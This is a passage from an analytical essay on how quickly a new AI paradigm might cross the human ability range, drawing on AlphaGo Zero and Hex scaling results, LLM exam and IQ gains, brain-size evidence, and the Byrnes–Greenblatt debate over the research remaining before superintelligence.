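AlphaZero used its 5,000 chips to apply nearly the same method to chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go. *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues) reports that AlphaZero overtook the leading chess program after four hours, the leading shogi program after two, and AlphaGo Lee after 30. An earlier version of the paper, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017), gives eight hours for Go, evidently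 from a different run. On a single chip, the practice games would have taken more than two years for chess and about 17 years for the 30-hour Go result.

### How much ability the extra hours bought

Greenblatt used AlphaGo Zero's training curve to estimate how much ability a system gains from ten times more compute. In a footnote to his essay for Redwood Research, he reads the program's rating as about 2,400 at hour 15 and 4,000 at hour 40. He takes 2,400 to be the level of about the 1,000th-best human player and 4,000 to be somewhat better than the best human. If the hardware stayed the same, the program had used about 2.7 times (40/15) as much compute by hour 40 as by hour 15.

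In a field of 100,000 players, the 1,000th best is about 2.3 SD above the median and the best about 4.3 SD, a difference of roughly 1.9 SD. Therefore

gain per tenfold increase = 1.9 / log<sub>10</sub>(40/15) = 1.9 / 0.426 ≈ 4.5 SD

With a million players, the difference is about 1.7 SD and the gain is 3.9 SD. Greenblatt puts the result at close to 4 SD but settles on a range of 2 to 4 SD because of problems with the method.

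His reading fits the timing in DeepMind's paper. A straight line between his two points gives a rating of 3,744 at hour 36, when AlphaGo Zero overtook AlphaGo Lee, which was rated 3,739. The match is this close partly by luck, since DeepMind calculated the two ratings from games with different time limits.

Greenblatt cautions about the learning rate, which sets how much each training step changes the network. Developers usually lower it late in a run, which often brings a sudden improvement and makes progress in the late hours look unusually fast. This probably didn't distort his estimate, because DeepMind first lowered the rate after 400,000 of the 700,000 steps, or around hour 41 if the steps were evenly spaced.

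His caution about network size matters more. A smaller network needs less compute per move, so it can play more games early on, while a larger one ends up stronger. With only 15 hours of compute, DeepMind could have chosen a smaller network and probably reached more than 2,400. The extra hours would then have added less improvement than the curve suggests.

Comparing two separate runs gives a much lower figure. DeepMind also trained a network twice as deep for 40 days, and it reached a rating of 5,185, about 1,450 points above AlphaGo Lee's level. That run included 29 million games, while the three-day run had played about 2.5 million by hour 36. Allowing for the deeper network, the longer run used roughly 24 times as much compute. The gain was therefore around 1,050 points per tenfold increase in compute, compared with 3,750 for the stretch Greenblatt measured.

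If 1,600 points equal 1.9 SD, as in his reading, 1,050 points equal about 1.2 SD. Even this may be too high, because the 40-day version was rated with five seconds a move, while the curve for the three-day run used 0.4 seconds. But it could instead be too low, because the comparison covers play above the best human level, where gains may have been harder to make. The difference matters for takeoff. At 4 SD per tenfold increase in compute, a system would need 18 times more compute to cross a range of 5 SD, but at 1.2 SD it would need nearly 15,000 times more.

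Much of AlphaGo Zero's strength also comes from looking ahead during play. Without search, the network from the 40-day run is rated 2,130 points lower, at 3,055. *ELF OpenGo* (2019), on Facebook's reproduction of AlphaZero, reports that doubling search adds about 200 points even after training has finished. Greenblatt thinks the gain from training might be closer to 1 SD per tenfold increase if the program could not search. That estimate may be a better guide to tasks in which a system can't try out thousands of actions before choosing one.

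### Separately trained agents in Hex

Greenblatt notes that he had no ratings from separate runs that each made the best use of their compute. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, comes close to providing them for Hex, a simpler game. Two players take turns placing pieces, and the first to connect their two sides of the board wins. Jones chose Hex partly because he could make it harder just by enlarging the board.

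He trained about 200 agents with AlphaZero's method, on boards from 3×3 to 9×9. The smallest network had a single artificial neuron and the largest had eight layers of 1,024. He saved copies of each agent during training and rated them by having them play one another. For each amount of compute, he then looked at the strongest agent, whatever its size. This largely avoids judging a large network early in its training, when a smaller one would have done better with the same compute.

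Between random play and perfect play, each tenfold increase in compute added about 500 Elo points. An agent with twice as much compute as its opponent won roughly two-thirds of the games. The Elo gain was the same on every size of board, but each step up in size multiplied the compute needed for perfect play by seven. Perfect play on the 9×9 board therefore needed more than 100,000 times as much compute as on the 3×3 board.

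Jones had wondered whether an agent's strength would jump when it discovered some key insight. He found no such jumps, though he warns that this could be specific to Hex. *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (2022) studied agents of different sizes in Connect Four and Pentago, repeating each training run six times. According to *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024), those agents also improved in proportion to the logarithm of compute. These results are some evidence against Yudkowsky's expectation of sudden leaps, but they only cover adding compute to a fixed method, not changing the method.

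Jones's 500 points are about half the gain between DeepMind's two Go runs and less than a seventh of the gain within one run. The points can't be converted directly into SD because he rated his agents against perfect play, not against people, and a point in Hex may represent a different amount of skill from a point in Go. Still, both comparisons suggest that 4 SD is too high for runs planned separately, and I would put more weight on the lower end of Greenblatt's range or below it.

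The experiments also needed little compute. All the training took about 500 hours on gaming graphics cards, and one card could learn perfect play on the 9×9 board in just under three hours. Agents could make up for less training by searching more during play. Ten times more training cut the search needed by a factor of about 15.

### Why the record supports both sides

AlphaGo Zero gained about 1,600 points in the 25 hours that Greenblatt examined. DeepMind's researchers took 15 months to make a similar gain, 1,714 points, between the first AlphaGo and AlphaGo Master. The first AlphaGo, rated 3,144, beat the European champion in October 2015, and AlphaGo Master, rated 4,858, beat top professionals 60–0 in January 2017.

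The 25 hours don't include the research that made the run possible. The program NeuroGo was learning Go by self-play in 1996, but it reached only a weak amateur level. AlphaGo Zero had a better search method, much faster chips and a better network. When Silver and colleagues tested the network's design separately, a newer type of layer added more than 600 points, and combining two networks into one added about 600 more. Together, these two improvements equal three-quarters of the gain Greenblatt measured. DeepMind had also tuned the search using a network from a preliminary run.

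Byrnes can accept all of this, because he expects the long period of research to come before the new method looks impressive. AlphaZero supports his view that little work may remain after that. DeepMind used the same network design and nearly the same settings for chess and shogi, and within hours the program overtook specialised programs that people had been improving for years.

But DeepMind started with imitation, as Greenblatt expects developers to do with a new paradigm. The versions that beat the European champion, Lee Sedol and the top professionals had all learned from human games first, and AlphaGo Zero, which learned without them, came later. DeepMind also relied on large computers at first. The first AlphaGo needed 176 graphics chips just to play, while AlphaGo Zero needed four specialised chips (Google DeepMind, 2017).

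DeepMind's 15 months are probably a better comparison for takeoff than 25 hours or 30 years. They include the research between one strong version and the next, but not the decades when Go programs were too weak to matter.

### What carries over to work without rules or scores

Besides an exact score, AlphaGo Zero had a perfect simulator, because the rules of Go specify what happens after every move. It also had at most 362 options per turn, and self-play always gave it an opponent of about the right strength. Scientists have none of these advantages in most of their research. StarCraft is slightly closer to ordinary work because it hides part of the battlefield from each player. It still has a simulator and a clear winner, yet AlphaStar reached the level of the best professionals without clearly passing it.

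The biggest difference between Go and experimental science may be the speed of feedback. If each of AlphaGo Zero's 4.9 million practice games had been a week-long laboratory experiment, 10,000 laboratories working in parallel would have needed more than nine years. A person who plays ten games of Go a day for 30 years plays about 110,000, and the same laboratories could do that many experiments in 11 weeks. Crossing the human range quickly in experimental science therefore depends heavily on Byrnes's claim that a brain-like system would learn from about as little experience as a person does.

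Some intellectual work is much more like a game because a computer can check a formal mathematical proof or measure whether a program runs faster, so a system could practise these tasks millions of times. AI built on a new paradigm might cross the human range in mathematics and parts of programming within days, but take years in fields where people disagree about what counts as a good result. AI research contains both kinds of work, since measuring the speed of a training program takes minutes, while finding out whether an idea still works in a very large training run can take months.

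## How much ability ten times more compute buys

Go and Hex players have exact ratings, but lawyers and scientists don't, so estimating what a general AI gains from extra compute requires another measure. In his June 2025 essay for Redwood Research, Greenblatt used standard deviations (SD) within a profession and estimated that each order of magnitude (OOM) of effective compute adds about 1.2 SD:

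gain in SD = 1.2 × log<sub>10</sub>(factor by which effective compute grows)

A hundredfold increase in compute would add 2.4 SD, which takes a system from the median of its profession to the top 1%. That figure is more precise than Greenblatt's own estimate. He thinks a tenfold increase adds perhaps a bit more than 1 SD, with huge error bars.

In his model, a tenfold increase also allows three times as many copies of the system, each running 1.25 times as fast. A better algorithm can make an AI smarter, faster or able to run on less compute, and he assumes developers would take some of each. If they cared only about ability, he thinks they might get 1.3 or 1.4 SD. He chose these figures for the period after AI has automated AI research, and he suspects today's gain is lower. A new paradigm would have to cross much of the human range before that point, so 1.2 SD may be too high for most of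 the crossing.

### Standard deviations or ranks

Greenblatt also considered a simpler model, in which each tenfold increase in compute improves a system's rank in its profession by a factor of 20. The table applies both models to a system that starts at the median of a profession of two million people. "Best of 500 Earths" means as good as the best member of the profession across 500 Earths, each with its own two million members.

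| Increase in effective compute | SD above the median, at 1.2 per OOM | Rank in the SD model | Rank in the rank-order model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 10x | 1.2 | 230,000 | 50,000 |
| 100x | 2.4 | 16,000 | 2,500 |
| 1,000x | 3.6 | 320 | 125 |
| 10,000x | 4.8 | 2 | 6 |
| 100,000x | 6.0 | best of 500 Earths | best of 3 Earths |
| 1,000,000x | 7.2 | best of 1.7 million Earths | best of 64 Earths |

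The early rows of the last column are rough, because Greenblatt meant the rank-order model to apply only to about the top quarter of a profession.

Crossing the whole human range takes a similar amount of compute in both models, about 4.2 OOMs in the SD model and 4.6 in the rank-order model. In the rank-order model, the system overtakes 95% of the people still ahead of it with every tenfold increase in compute. In the SD model, that share rises from 77% with the first tenfold increase to 99.5% with the fourth, so progress through the ranks speeds up towards the top. Getting from 1,000th place to first takes 1.4 OOMs in the SD model but 2.3 in the rank-order model.

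Greenblatt expects the rank-order model to be more accurate near the top of the human range, because AI has historically taken a long time to get through it, but he thinks the model is much too slow above that range. He guesses that the best Go program anyone could now build with 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP would be 3 to 8 OOMs past the point where programs overtook the best human, and would easily beat the best player from a billion Earths. Reaching that level would take almost 7 OOMs beyond the best human under the rank-order model, but only about 2.5 under the SD model.

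Neither model has a theory behind it, and there may be no natural unit of ability for such a theory to use. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, points out that one degree Celsius always means the same amount of extra heat, but nobody has a scale on which one point always means the same amount of extra capability. Test scores can show that one system is better than another, but not how much better. The SD has the same problem. Test publishers rescale raw IQ results to fit a bell curve, so the step from 100 to 115 may not add the same amount of ability as the step from 145 to 160. A constant gain per OOM is therefore a convenient assumption.

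### What LLMs have gained

Greenblatt's main evidence is a comparison of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on exams that many people also take. He converted each model's percentile among human candidates into SDs and subtracted one from the other. Moving from the 40th percentile to the 83rd, for example, is a gain of 1.2 SD.

| Exam | GPT-4's lead over GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|
| SAT (university entrance), reading and maths | 0.5 SD |
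| GRE (graduate school entrance), quantitative | 1.0 SD |
| LSAT (law school entrance) | 1.2 SD |
| GRE, verbal | 1.4 SD |
| AP calculus (advanced school maths) | 1.9 SD |

The average of these five is 1.2 SD. Greenblatt thinks GPT-4 had 10 to 30 times as much effective compute as GPT-3.5, or 1 to 1.5 OOMs, which makes the gain between 0.8 and 1.2 SD per OOM.

Greenblatt found a similar gain in OpenAI's first reasoning models, o1-preview, o1 and o3, which work through a problem before answering. On Codeforces, a site for programming contests, and on AIME, a mathematics competition for American school students, each model was about 1 SD better than the one before. OpenAI said that o3 used ten times as much compute as o1, and Greenblatt thinks a similar increase between o1-preview and o1 is plausible. The gains also looked more equal when measured in SDs than in rank.

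But those tenfold increases count only reinforcement learning, the second stage of training. A reader of Greenblatt's essay objected that this could make the gain look too small. If reinforcement learning took as much compute as the first stage for o3, a tenth as much for o1 and a hundredth as much for o1-preview, total compute would only have doubled between o1-preview and o3. A gain of 2 SDs from a doubling is almost 7 SD per OOM. Greenblatt replied that it was reasonable to count only reinforcement learning because it probably produced most of the improvement on contest problems. That makes sense for these contests, but it means we can't learn much from the o-series about the gain from scaling up everything at once.

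All these models are now old, and the exams tested candidates for a profession rather than people already practising it. Another reader of the essay used a virology test that experts have also taken. GPT-4 Turbo scored at the 43rd percentile of experts, and o3 reached the 94th in April 2025. The reader calculated a gain of 0.9 SD a year by dating GPT-4 Turbo to June 2023, but OpenAI released it that November, which would make the gain about 1.2 SD a year.

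More recent figures come from Maxim Lott's TrackingAI project, which gives LLMs an IQ test that it keeps offline so they are less likely to have seen the questions. The best score rose from about 90 in early 2024 to about 125 in the first half of 2026. One SD of IQ is 15 points, so this is about 1 SD a year. At Greenblatt's growth rate of 1.2 OOMs a year, the virology and IQ results both come to between 0.75 and 1 SD per OOM, slightly below his figure.

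The gain per OOM depends on how fast effective compute has grown, which is very uncertain. If it grew 50-fold a year instead of 15-fold, a gain of 1 SD a year would be only 0.6 SD per OOM. This uncertainty hardly matters for LLMs, because a forecaster can extrapolate the gain per year directly. At 0.9 to 1.2 SD a year, crossing 5 SD takes between four and six years. A new paradigm has no such record, and it might get several OOMs of compute at once, in which case the gain per OOM would matter a great deal.

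### What brain size suggests

Greenblatt derives a much higher estimate from human brains. People with larger brains have slightly higher IQs on average, and he extrapolates this relationship to a brain ten times the normal size.

An increase of one SD in brain volume is an increase of about 12%. If each further SD adds another 12% to the result, like compound interest, a tenfold increase takes

log 10 / log 1.12 ≈ 20 SD of brain size

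He takes the correlation between brain volume and IQ to be about 0.3, so one SD of brain volume predicts 0.3 SD of IQ, and 20 SDs of brain volume predict 6 SD of IQ. If training compute is proportional to brain volume, each tenfold increase in compute adds 6 SD, five times his figure for AI.

Compute may rise faster than brain volume, which would lower the estimate. A larger brain has more neurons, and each may connect to more of the others. If the number of synapses rose with the square of the volume, tenfold compute would correspond to a brain only about three times as large. That is a 10 SD increase in brain volume, and the gain in ability would be 3 SD. Greenblatt also tries an intermediate case, where a 12% larger brain has 19% more synapses. He gives the gain as 5 SD, but the correct result from his numbers is about 4 SD.

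Training data can have the same effect. When LLM developers enlarge a network, they usually enlarge its training data in proportion, so a network ten times as large takes about 100 times as much compute to train. If brains are compared with AI on that basis, the gain is again 3 SD per OOM. Greenblatt doesn't combine this with the assumption about synapses, but both could be true, in which case compute would rise with the fourth power of brain volume and the gain would be only 1.5 SD per OOM.

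The table shows how the estimate changes with the correlation. The values 0.10, 0.24 and 0.37 are the lowest, central and highest estimates from the largest review of the evidence.

| Compute rises with | SD of brain size per OOM | Gain at 0.10 | Gain at 0.24 | Gain at 0.30 | Gain at 0.37 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volume | 20.3 | 2.0 | 4.9 | 6.1 | 7.5 |
| Volume to the power of 1.5 | 13.5 | 1.4 | 3.3 | 4.1 | 5.0 |
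| Volume squared | 10.2 | 1.0 | 2.4 | 3.0 | 3.8 |
| Volume to the fourth power | 5.1 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 1.5 | 1.9 |

That review, *Of differing methods, disputed estimates and discordant interpretations* (Pietschnig, Gerdesmann and colleagues, 2022), covers 86 studies with more than 26,000 participants. An early brain-scan study had reported a correlation of 0.51, but later ones mostly found much lower correlations. Researchers can reasonably disagree about which studies to include and how to combine them, so Pietschnig and colleagues calculated the result in many different ways. Three-quarters of the reasonable calculations gave 0.26 or less, and selective publication had probably inflated even these somewhat.

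Other estimates are slightly higher. *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences* reports a correlation of 0.276 among 18,426 people in the UK Biobank, a large health study, and 0.39 in an analysis limited to healthy adults who had taken better intelligence tests. Greenblatt's 0.3 is within this range, but slightly above most of the estimates. Using 0.24 instead would reduce his 6 SD to about 5.

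### Whether brain size itself makes the difference

The estimate also assumes that larger brains cause higher IQs. Something else, such as good health in childhood, might increase both. Researchers can check this by comparing siblings, who share parents and much of their upbringing. Studies with fewer than 100 participants had found no tendency for the sibling with the larger brain to score higher. Lee, McGue and colleagues (2019), in *The causal influence of brain size on human intelligence*, compared more families and found that the sibling with the larger brain did tend to score higher.

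*Three Promising Directions in the Study of Intelligence With Genetic Methods* (Lee and Morris, 2025) describes a further check that uses genes. If brain size affects intelligence, any genetic variant that enlarges the brain should also raise IQ. The reverse need not hold, because a variant could raise IQ in another way, such as by improving how synapses adjust. One study found this pattern. All 24 of the variants most clearly linked to brain volume affected IQ in the same direction, but only 151 of the 243 variants linked to IQ affected brain volume in the same direction.

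Lee and Morris conclude that the link is probably causal, but note that the pattern weakens in larger genetic studies. They suspect that volume is a proxy for something more specific, such as the number of neurons in certain regions. Comparisons between species fit this idea. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Why Should Intelligence Be Related To Neuron Count?*, the number of neurons in the cortex predicts an animal's intelligence better than brain size does, and crows and parrots are clever because they pack many tiny neurons into tiny brains. Men also have considerably larger brains than women on average, with little or no difference in average intelligence, so other features of the brain must be able to make up for size.

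Greenblatt lists reasons why 6 SD might be too high. Ageing shrinks the brain and lowers test scores in other ways, and people with fewer harmful mutations may have both larger and better-working brains. A brain ten times as large would also take ten times as much compute to run, whereas an AI trained with ten times as much compute typically takes only about three times as much to run. On the other hand, a larger AI might gain more from its size than people with larger brains do, because it can have more training data, while they don't get longer childhoods to learn in.

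### From living people to a brain ten times the size

Even if greater brain volume causes greater ability among living people, the relationship may not hold for a tenfold increase. Someone 3 SD above average in brain volume has only about twice the volume of someone 3 SD below, so the calculation extrapolates from a roughly twofold range to a tenfold one.

The predicted gain also depends heavily on whether the 12% is compounded or added. For a person 2 SD above average, compounding gives a brain 25% larger than average, while adding 12% of the average twice gives 24%. No study of living people could detect that difference. But for a tenfold increase, adding gives 75 SD of brain size instead of 20, which raises the predicted gain from 6 SD to more than 22.

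*How many OOMs of compute span the human range?* (tickybob, 2025) makes a similar estimate using the adding rule. It assumes that one SD of neuron count is 17% and that neuron count explains 5% of the variation in intelligence (a correlation of 0.22). A genius 6.5 SD above the median, roughly the best of ten billion people, would then correspond to a brain with about six times the normal number of neurons. If compute rises with the square of that number, the genius needs about 35 times as much compute as the median person. That is 1.5 OOMs, or a gain of 4.2 SD per OOM. If the 17% steps compounded instead, the genius would need about 95 times the normal number of neurons and 9,000 times as much compute, and the gain would fall to 1.6 SD per OOM.

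*Scaling laws vs individual differences* notes that people's abilities differ far more than their small differences in brain size can explain, if brains gain from size as slowly as neural networks do. The other 95% of the variation may come mostly from small defects, such as mutations that make signals between neurons noisier. A brain without these defects might be much cleverer than any actual person's without being any larger. If so, taking an AI from the level of an average researcher to that of a brilliant one would mostly mean fixing faults in its algorithm, which might take almost no extra compute once someone has found them.

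Brain size is therefore weak evidence for any particular number, but it makes gains well above 1 SD per OOM plausible, which is mainly how Greenblatt uses it. He gives more weight to the record of machine learning, but the brain comparison raises his best guess, and he expects AI to move closer to the brain's rate as it improves. The comparison should get more weight for Byrnes's brain-like AGI than for LLMs, because such a system would use the same kind of algorithm as the human brains the data come from. For a new paradigm unlike the brain, LLMs and game programs are probably the better guide, and most of their results are close to 1 SD per OOM.

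### How long the crossing would take

With a gain per OOM and a rate at which effective compute grows, the crossing time follows:

years = width of the range in SD / (SD gained per OOM × OOMs per year)

Crossing a human range of 5 SD would take about 3.5 years using Greenblatt's figures of 1.2 SD per OOM and 1.2 OOMs a year (5 / (1.2 × 1.2)). If the gain were 5 SD per OOM, the crossing would need one OOM, which takes ten months at the same rate.

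A hardware overhang shortens both times. If the method first works with 1/5,000 of the compute available for one training run, the overhang is 3.7 orders of magnitude.

| Gain per OOM | OOMs needed for 5 SD | Time with no overhang | Time with an overhang of 3.7 OOMs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 SD | 5 | 4.2 years | one larger run, then 13 months |
| 1.2 SD | 4.2 | 3.5 years | one larger run, then 5 months |
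| 2.4 SD | 2.1 | 21 months | one run 120 times larger |
| 5 SD | 1 | 10 months | one run 10 times larger |

With the overhang, even a gain of 1.2 standard deviations per tenfold increase in compute covers most of the human range in a single scale-up. A low gain would therefore make takeoff slow only if the method already uses a lot of compute when it enters the human range.

The last column assumes that the method is at the level of a median professional when the overhang becomes available. A method that attracts attention earlier would use up part of the overhang below the human range. If it started 3 SD below the median, where a person would be hopeless at the job, the overhang would raise it by 4.4 SD at 1.2 SD per OOM, to 1.4 SD above the median. The remaining 3.6 SD to the level of the best human would take another two and a half years. At 5 SD per OOM, the same overhang would still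 take it far past the best human. The starting level therefore matters most when the gain per OOM is small.

The growth rate of effective compute could also differ. If the largest training runs kept growing fivefold a year and algorithms for the new method improved 60-fold a year, the fastest rate anyone has proposed for LLMs, effective compute would grow by about 2.5 OOMs a year. At a gain of 1.2 SD per OOM, the new method would then cross the human range in about 20 months with no overhang. If hardware stopped growing and algorithms improved only threefold a year, crossing it would take almost nine years.

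Tom Davidson's work on takeoff offers a rough check. He estimated the increase in effective compute between an AI that could do 20% of human jobs and one that could do all of them. As Astral Codex Ten reports, he noted that the brains of dull and clever people differ in size by less than one OOM, which suggests a small gap. But GPT-4 had about two OOMs more effective compute than GPT-3, and that improvement looked smaller than the one he was estimating, which suggests a larger gap. He settled on one to nine OOMs, with about four most likely. At 1.2 OOMs a year, four would take a little over three years, close to the result from Greenblatt's 1.2 SD. The agreement does not strongly confirm either estimate, because both rely on the progress of LLMs.

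In his reply to Byrnes, Greenblatt wrote that he could easily imagine the gain rising to between 4 and 6 SD per OOM at the point of AGI, as in the faster rows of the table. AI would then cross the human range in months or perhaps weeks, though probably not in days. He considers this plausible but unlikely.

### Skills that cross at different times

All these calculations treat ability as one number, but an AI can be far above the human range at one task and below it at another. The clearest measurements come from LLMs. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* introduced a method for putting models that have taken different tests on a single scale, and *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone* added people to that scale. The scale didn't fit both people and models, because most people do almost perfectly on visual puzzles and little better than guessing on graduate-level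 science questions, while many LLMs have shown the opposite pattern.

*A Four Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), from the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, therefore scores each person and model on four separate abilities. It compares the models with nine levels of human skill, from an average person up to a committee of experts. One of the abilities, answering older types of test question, is of little use here because nobody has run those tests on the latest models. The other three show how much an AI's standing relative to people can vary between abilities at a single time, here late August 2026.

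| Ability | Best LLMs | If the recent trend continues |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | probably above every human level | already across |
| Long practical tasks, such as software projects | about level with a skilled generalist | past a committee of experts by mid-2027 |
| Abstract puzzles | above the average person, below experts | level with an expert by spring 2027, past top performers by mid-2028 |

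The models' lead in science is partly due to what the tests measure. On one set of chemistry questions, an expert scored 43% and the best model 81%, mainly because the model could recall facts from the whole field, but doing research requires much more than recalling facts.

The dates are also uncertain, because the data contain only 6% of the possible combinations of test and test-taker. Four of the ten runs of the analysis placed people differently, with LLMs about to pass every human level on long tasks but still below the average person on puzzles.

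Unevenness like this can make an AI take much longer to cross the human range in a whole profession than in any one skill. Suppose a job needs two skills, and an AI reaches the median in one of them three years before the other. If each skill takes 3.5 years to cross, the whole job takes 6.5 years. If a gain of 5 SD per OOM cuts the time for each skill to ten months, the job still takes almost four years. That is less than a halving, even though the AI crosses each skill about four times as fast.

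The AI's strengths would meanwhile keep growing. At 1.2 SD per OOM and 1.2 OOMs a year, a three-year lead amounts to about 4.3 SD. When the AI matched the best person at its weaker skill, it would exceed the best person at its stronger skill by almost as much as that person exceeds the median. Such an AI would pass through the human range at different times for different skills. It could be extremely useful or dangerous well before it could do the whole job, and it might already be superhuman in most respects by the time it could.

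It is unclear whether a new paradigm's abilities would be as uneven as those of LLMs. LLMs are uneven partly because their training gives them more text than anyone could read but very little experience of carrying out long projects. A brain-like system that learned from its own experience might develop more as a person does, with related skills improving together. But AlphaGo Zero learned Go without human games, and it still learned ladders long after it had mastered things that people find harder. Any system that can practise some skills much faster than others will become uneven, whatever its algorithm.

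## How much research lies between the first useful version and superintelligence

These crossing times assume that a new paradigm would improve at a steady rate, as LLMs have. But a new method that is already useful might need only a few more ideas to reach superintelligence, or thousands. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes guesses that the remaining research would take 0–30 person-years. Fifteen people could do 30 person-years of work in two years, which is also his upper limit for the length of takeoff.

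Byrnes starts counting when the new method first does something "impressive and proto-AGI-ish". The method might help with AI research or the design of bioweapons, open up a huge new market, or simply strike people as intelligent. LLMs passed this point years ago. AlphaZero and its successors haven't, because they play games superbly but have almost no economic use. Byrnes also mentions probabilistic programming, a way of writing programs that handle uncertain quantities. It beats other methods on a few benchmarks and has some commercial uses, but most people ignore it. A method could spend decades and thousands of person-years of research short of the starting point without contradicting his estimate.

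The starting point also moves as LLMs improve, because a new method will struggle to get attention until it does something they can't. In 2019, writing a few coherent pages would have been enough. Today's LLMs can do that and also write software and answer graduate-level science questions, so a new method would have to be much better to impress anyone. Byrnes's claim therefore gets easier to satisfy each year, but we can infer less from it about how long the method would take to cross the human range, since part of the crossing could happen before he starts counting.

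### Two explanations for a fast takeoff

Byrnes contrasts his estimate with AI 2027, a month-by-month scenario from 2025 in which LLMs lead to ASI. In October 2027 of that scenario, a company runs 330,000 copies of a superhuman AI researcher, each thinking 57 times as fast as a person. Byrnes calculated how much work they would do in that month:

330,000 × 57 × 1/12 of a year ≈ 1.6 million person-years

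That is more than 50,000 times his own upper limit, and he asked what so many researchers would be doing all day.

One of the scenario's authors replied that the figure overstates the useful work, because 330,000 researchers working in parallel achieve much less than they would if the same work were done in sequence. They might be worth only 100 researchers who each worked 50 times faster, which would reduce the month's work to about 24,000 person-years. The copies would also have plenty of time to think but only one month's worth of computing for experiments, so they would put enormous effort into choosing and interpreting each one.

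The same author still expected at least thousands of person-years of research between the first importantly useful AI and ASI. People already put hundreds or low thousands of person-years into the most advanced AI each year, and the gap looked larger than one year of current progress. The author placed a scenario like Byrnes's at roughly the 95th percentile for speed, giving about a 5% chance of progress at least that fast.

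AI 2027 and Byrnes both describe a takeoff that could last only months, but they explain its speed differently. Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* has a simple formula that makes the difference clear:

rate of improvement in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the effort and skill that go into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Progress is faster when optimisation power is higher or recalcitrance is lower, but neither has a unit, so the formula can't produce a forecast. In AI 2027, the system is hard to improve and gets harder, but the number of AI researchers grows even faster. In Byrnes's scenario, the system is very easy to improve, so a few people are enough.

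Byrnes's argument therefore doesn't depend on recursive self-improvement, in which each AI designs a better one. He thinks this could happen but would only shorten the end of an already short period. Yudkowsky gave self-improvement a much larger role. Byrnes replies that an AI could do excellent AI research only because it had a general competence that carried over to every other field, so the decisive step would already have happened.

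His number is a guess, and it has changed. In a comment on AI 2027 shortly before his essay, he put it at "dozens or hundreds" of person-years. At 300 person-years, a team of 15 would need 20 years, while a company with 1,000 suitable researchers would need about four months if they could divide the work perfectly. So within his range of guesses, the length of takeoff could depend mainly on whether a large company noticed the method in time.

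Developers could also slow down deliberately, which in Bostrom's formula means applying less effort. Byrnes thinks this would require one group to be far ahead and keep its algorithm secret, and would gain months at best.

### Whether intelligence has a simple core

Byrnes expects so little research mainly because he thinks intelligence has a "simple(ish) core". The human cortex, which he thinks runs a single learning algorithm, consists of about 100 million repeating units, each with roughly six layers of neurons. Eight billion people share this brain design, and those who want to take up industrial design can learn it without a redesigned brain.

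He expects the same of AGI, which would remove most of the work that other people imagine. When a reader objected that the world is complicated, he questioned whether developers would have to spend person-years teaching the AI each subject separately, such as metallurgy or injection-moulding machinery. LLMs can answer textbook questions about injection moulding, though their developers never worked on that subject in particular.

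Greenblatt replies that LLMs have a simple core too. He thinks a 30-page guide could explain much of how a modern LLM works, but developing modern LLMs still took many years of research. He also thinks the brain is probably much more complex than an LLM, even counting only the parts that learn from scratch.

Byrnes thinks people overestimate the brain's complexity, but he also points out that a simple idea can take a long time to find. His example is the Riemann hypothesis, an unsolved problem in mathematics with a million-dollar prize, whose proof may turn out to be elegant. He uses it to explain why nobody has found the core of intelligence yet. The example supports Greenblatt's position just as much, because the ideas needed after the first useful version could also be simple and hard to find.

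Most of the measured gain in LLM efficiency seems to come from two changes, which supports Byrnes's argument. But measures of efficiency leave out much of what made LLMs useful. His own review, *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, has a separate category for improvements that he can't express as efficiency, including training on human feedback, long step-by-step reasoning, image handling, and tool use. Each is easy to describe, but Astral Codex Ten dates training on human feedback to 2022 and step-by-step reasoning to 2024, five and seven years after the transformer.

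The history of LLMs therefore fits Greenblatt's expectation of a simple core followed by years of further ideas. Byrnes could answer that developers had to invent these additions because LLMs learn by imitation. People work out for themselves how to reason in steps and use new tools, and a system that learned as people do might too. This is a good answer if the first impressive version already learns as well as a person, but Greenblatt and Byrnes disagree about whether it would.

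### Whether becoming useful is most of the work

Byrnes's second reason is that a system that doesn't imitate people has to develop human-level understanding from nothing. He can think of many obstacles that might stop it from reaching ASI, but all of them would also stop it from using language or doing intellectual work that LLMs can't. A system that could do such work would therefore have already overcome them. His example is AlphaZero. Getting such a program to the level of a skilled player took a great deal of work, and getting it far beyond that level took little.

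Greenblatt estimates that going from a skilled Go player to strongly superhuman play would take 30 to 300 times as much compute if developers planned each run properly, an increase he considers very small in some ways but not in others. A company with idle data centres could supply that compute without any further research, so the Go example supports Byrnes's view of how much research is needed.

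Another commenter on the essay gave a different reason why progress might slow near the top of the human range. People learn most of what they know from other people. A student can learn calculus in a year or two, although mathematicians needed generations to develop it. A brain-like system might likewise learn quickly from the world's textbooks and then slow down once it had learned what they contain, even if it never imitated anyone in the way an LLM does. It would then take longer to pass through the human range, but this would not necessarily mean more work for its developers, who could leave it to make its own discoveries.

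Greenblatt mainly answers that developers would add imitation. People learn without training on 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP worth of the best human work, but he thinks a modified version of the human learning algorithm would do better with that training. If imitation made early versions useful sooner, more of the research would come after the first useful version, and Byrnes's estimate would be too low.

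### Whether anything would hold progress up

Byrnes's third reason is that he can't see what would slow progress down. Once a system has reached human level, developers have obvious ways to improve it. They could enlarge it, speed it up, copy it, combine what the copies learn, or make it more interested in ideas than in gossip and status. Someone who agreed with Christiano would reply that developers would do these things earlier, to make up for a weaker algorithm. Byrnes accepts this for any one improvement but not for all of them at once. Gradual progress would therefore require an odd sort of obstacle, one that allows impressive work but prevents ASI even after hundreds of person-years of experiments.

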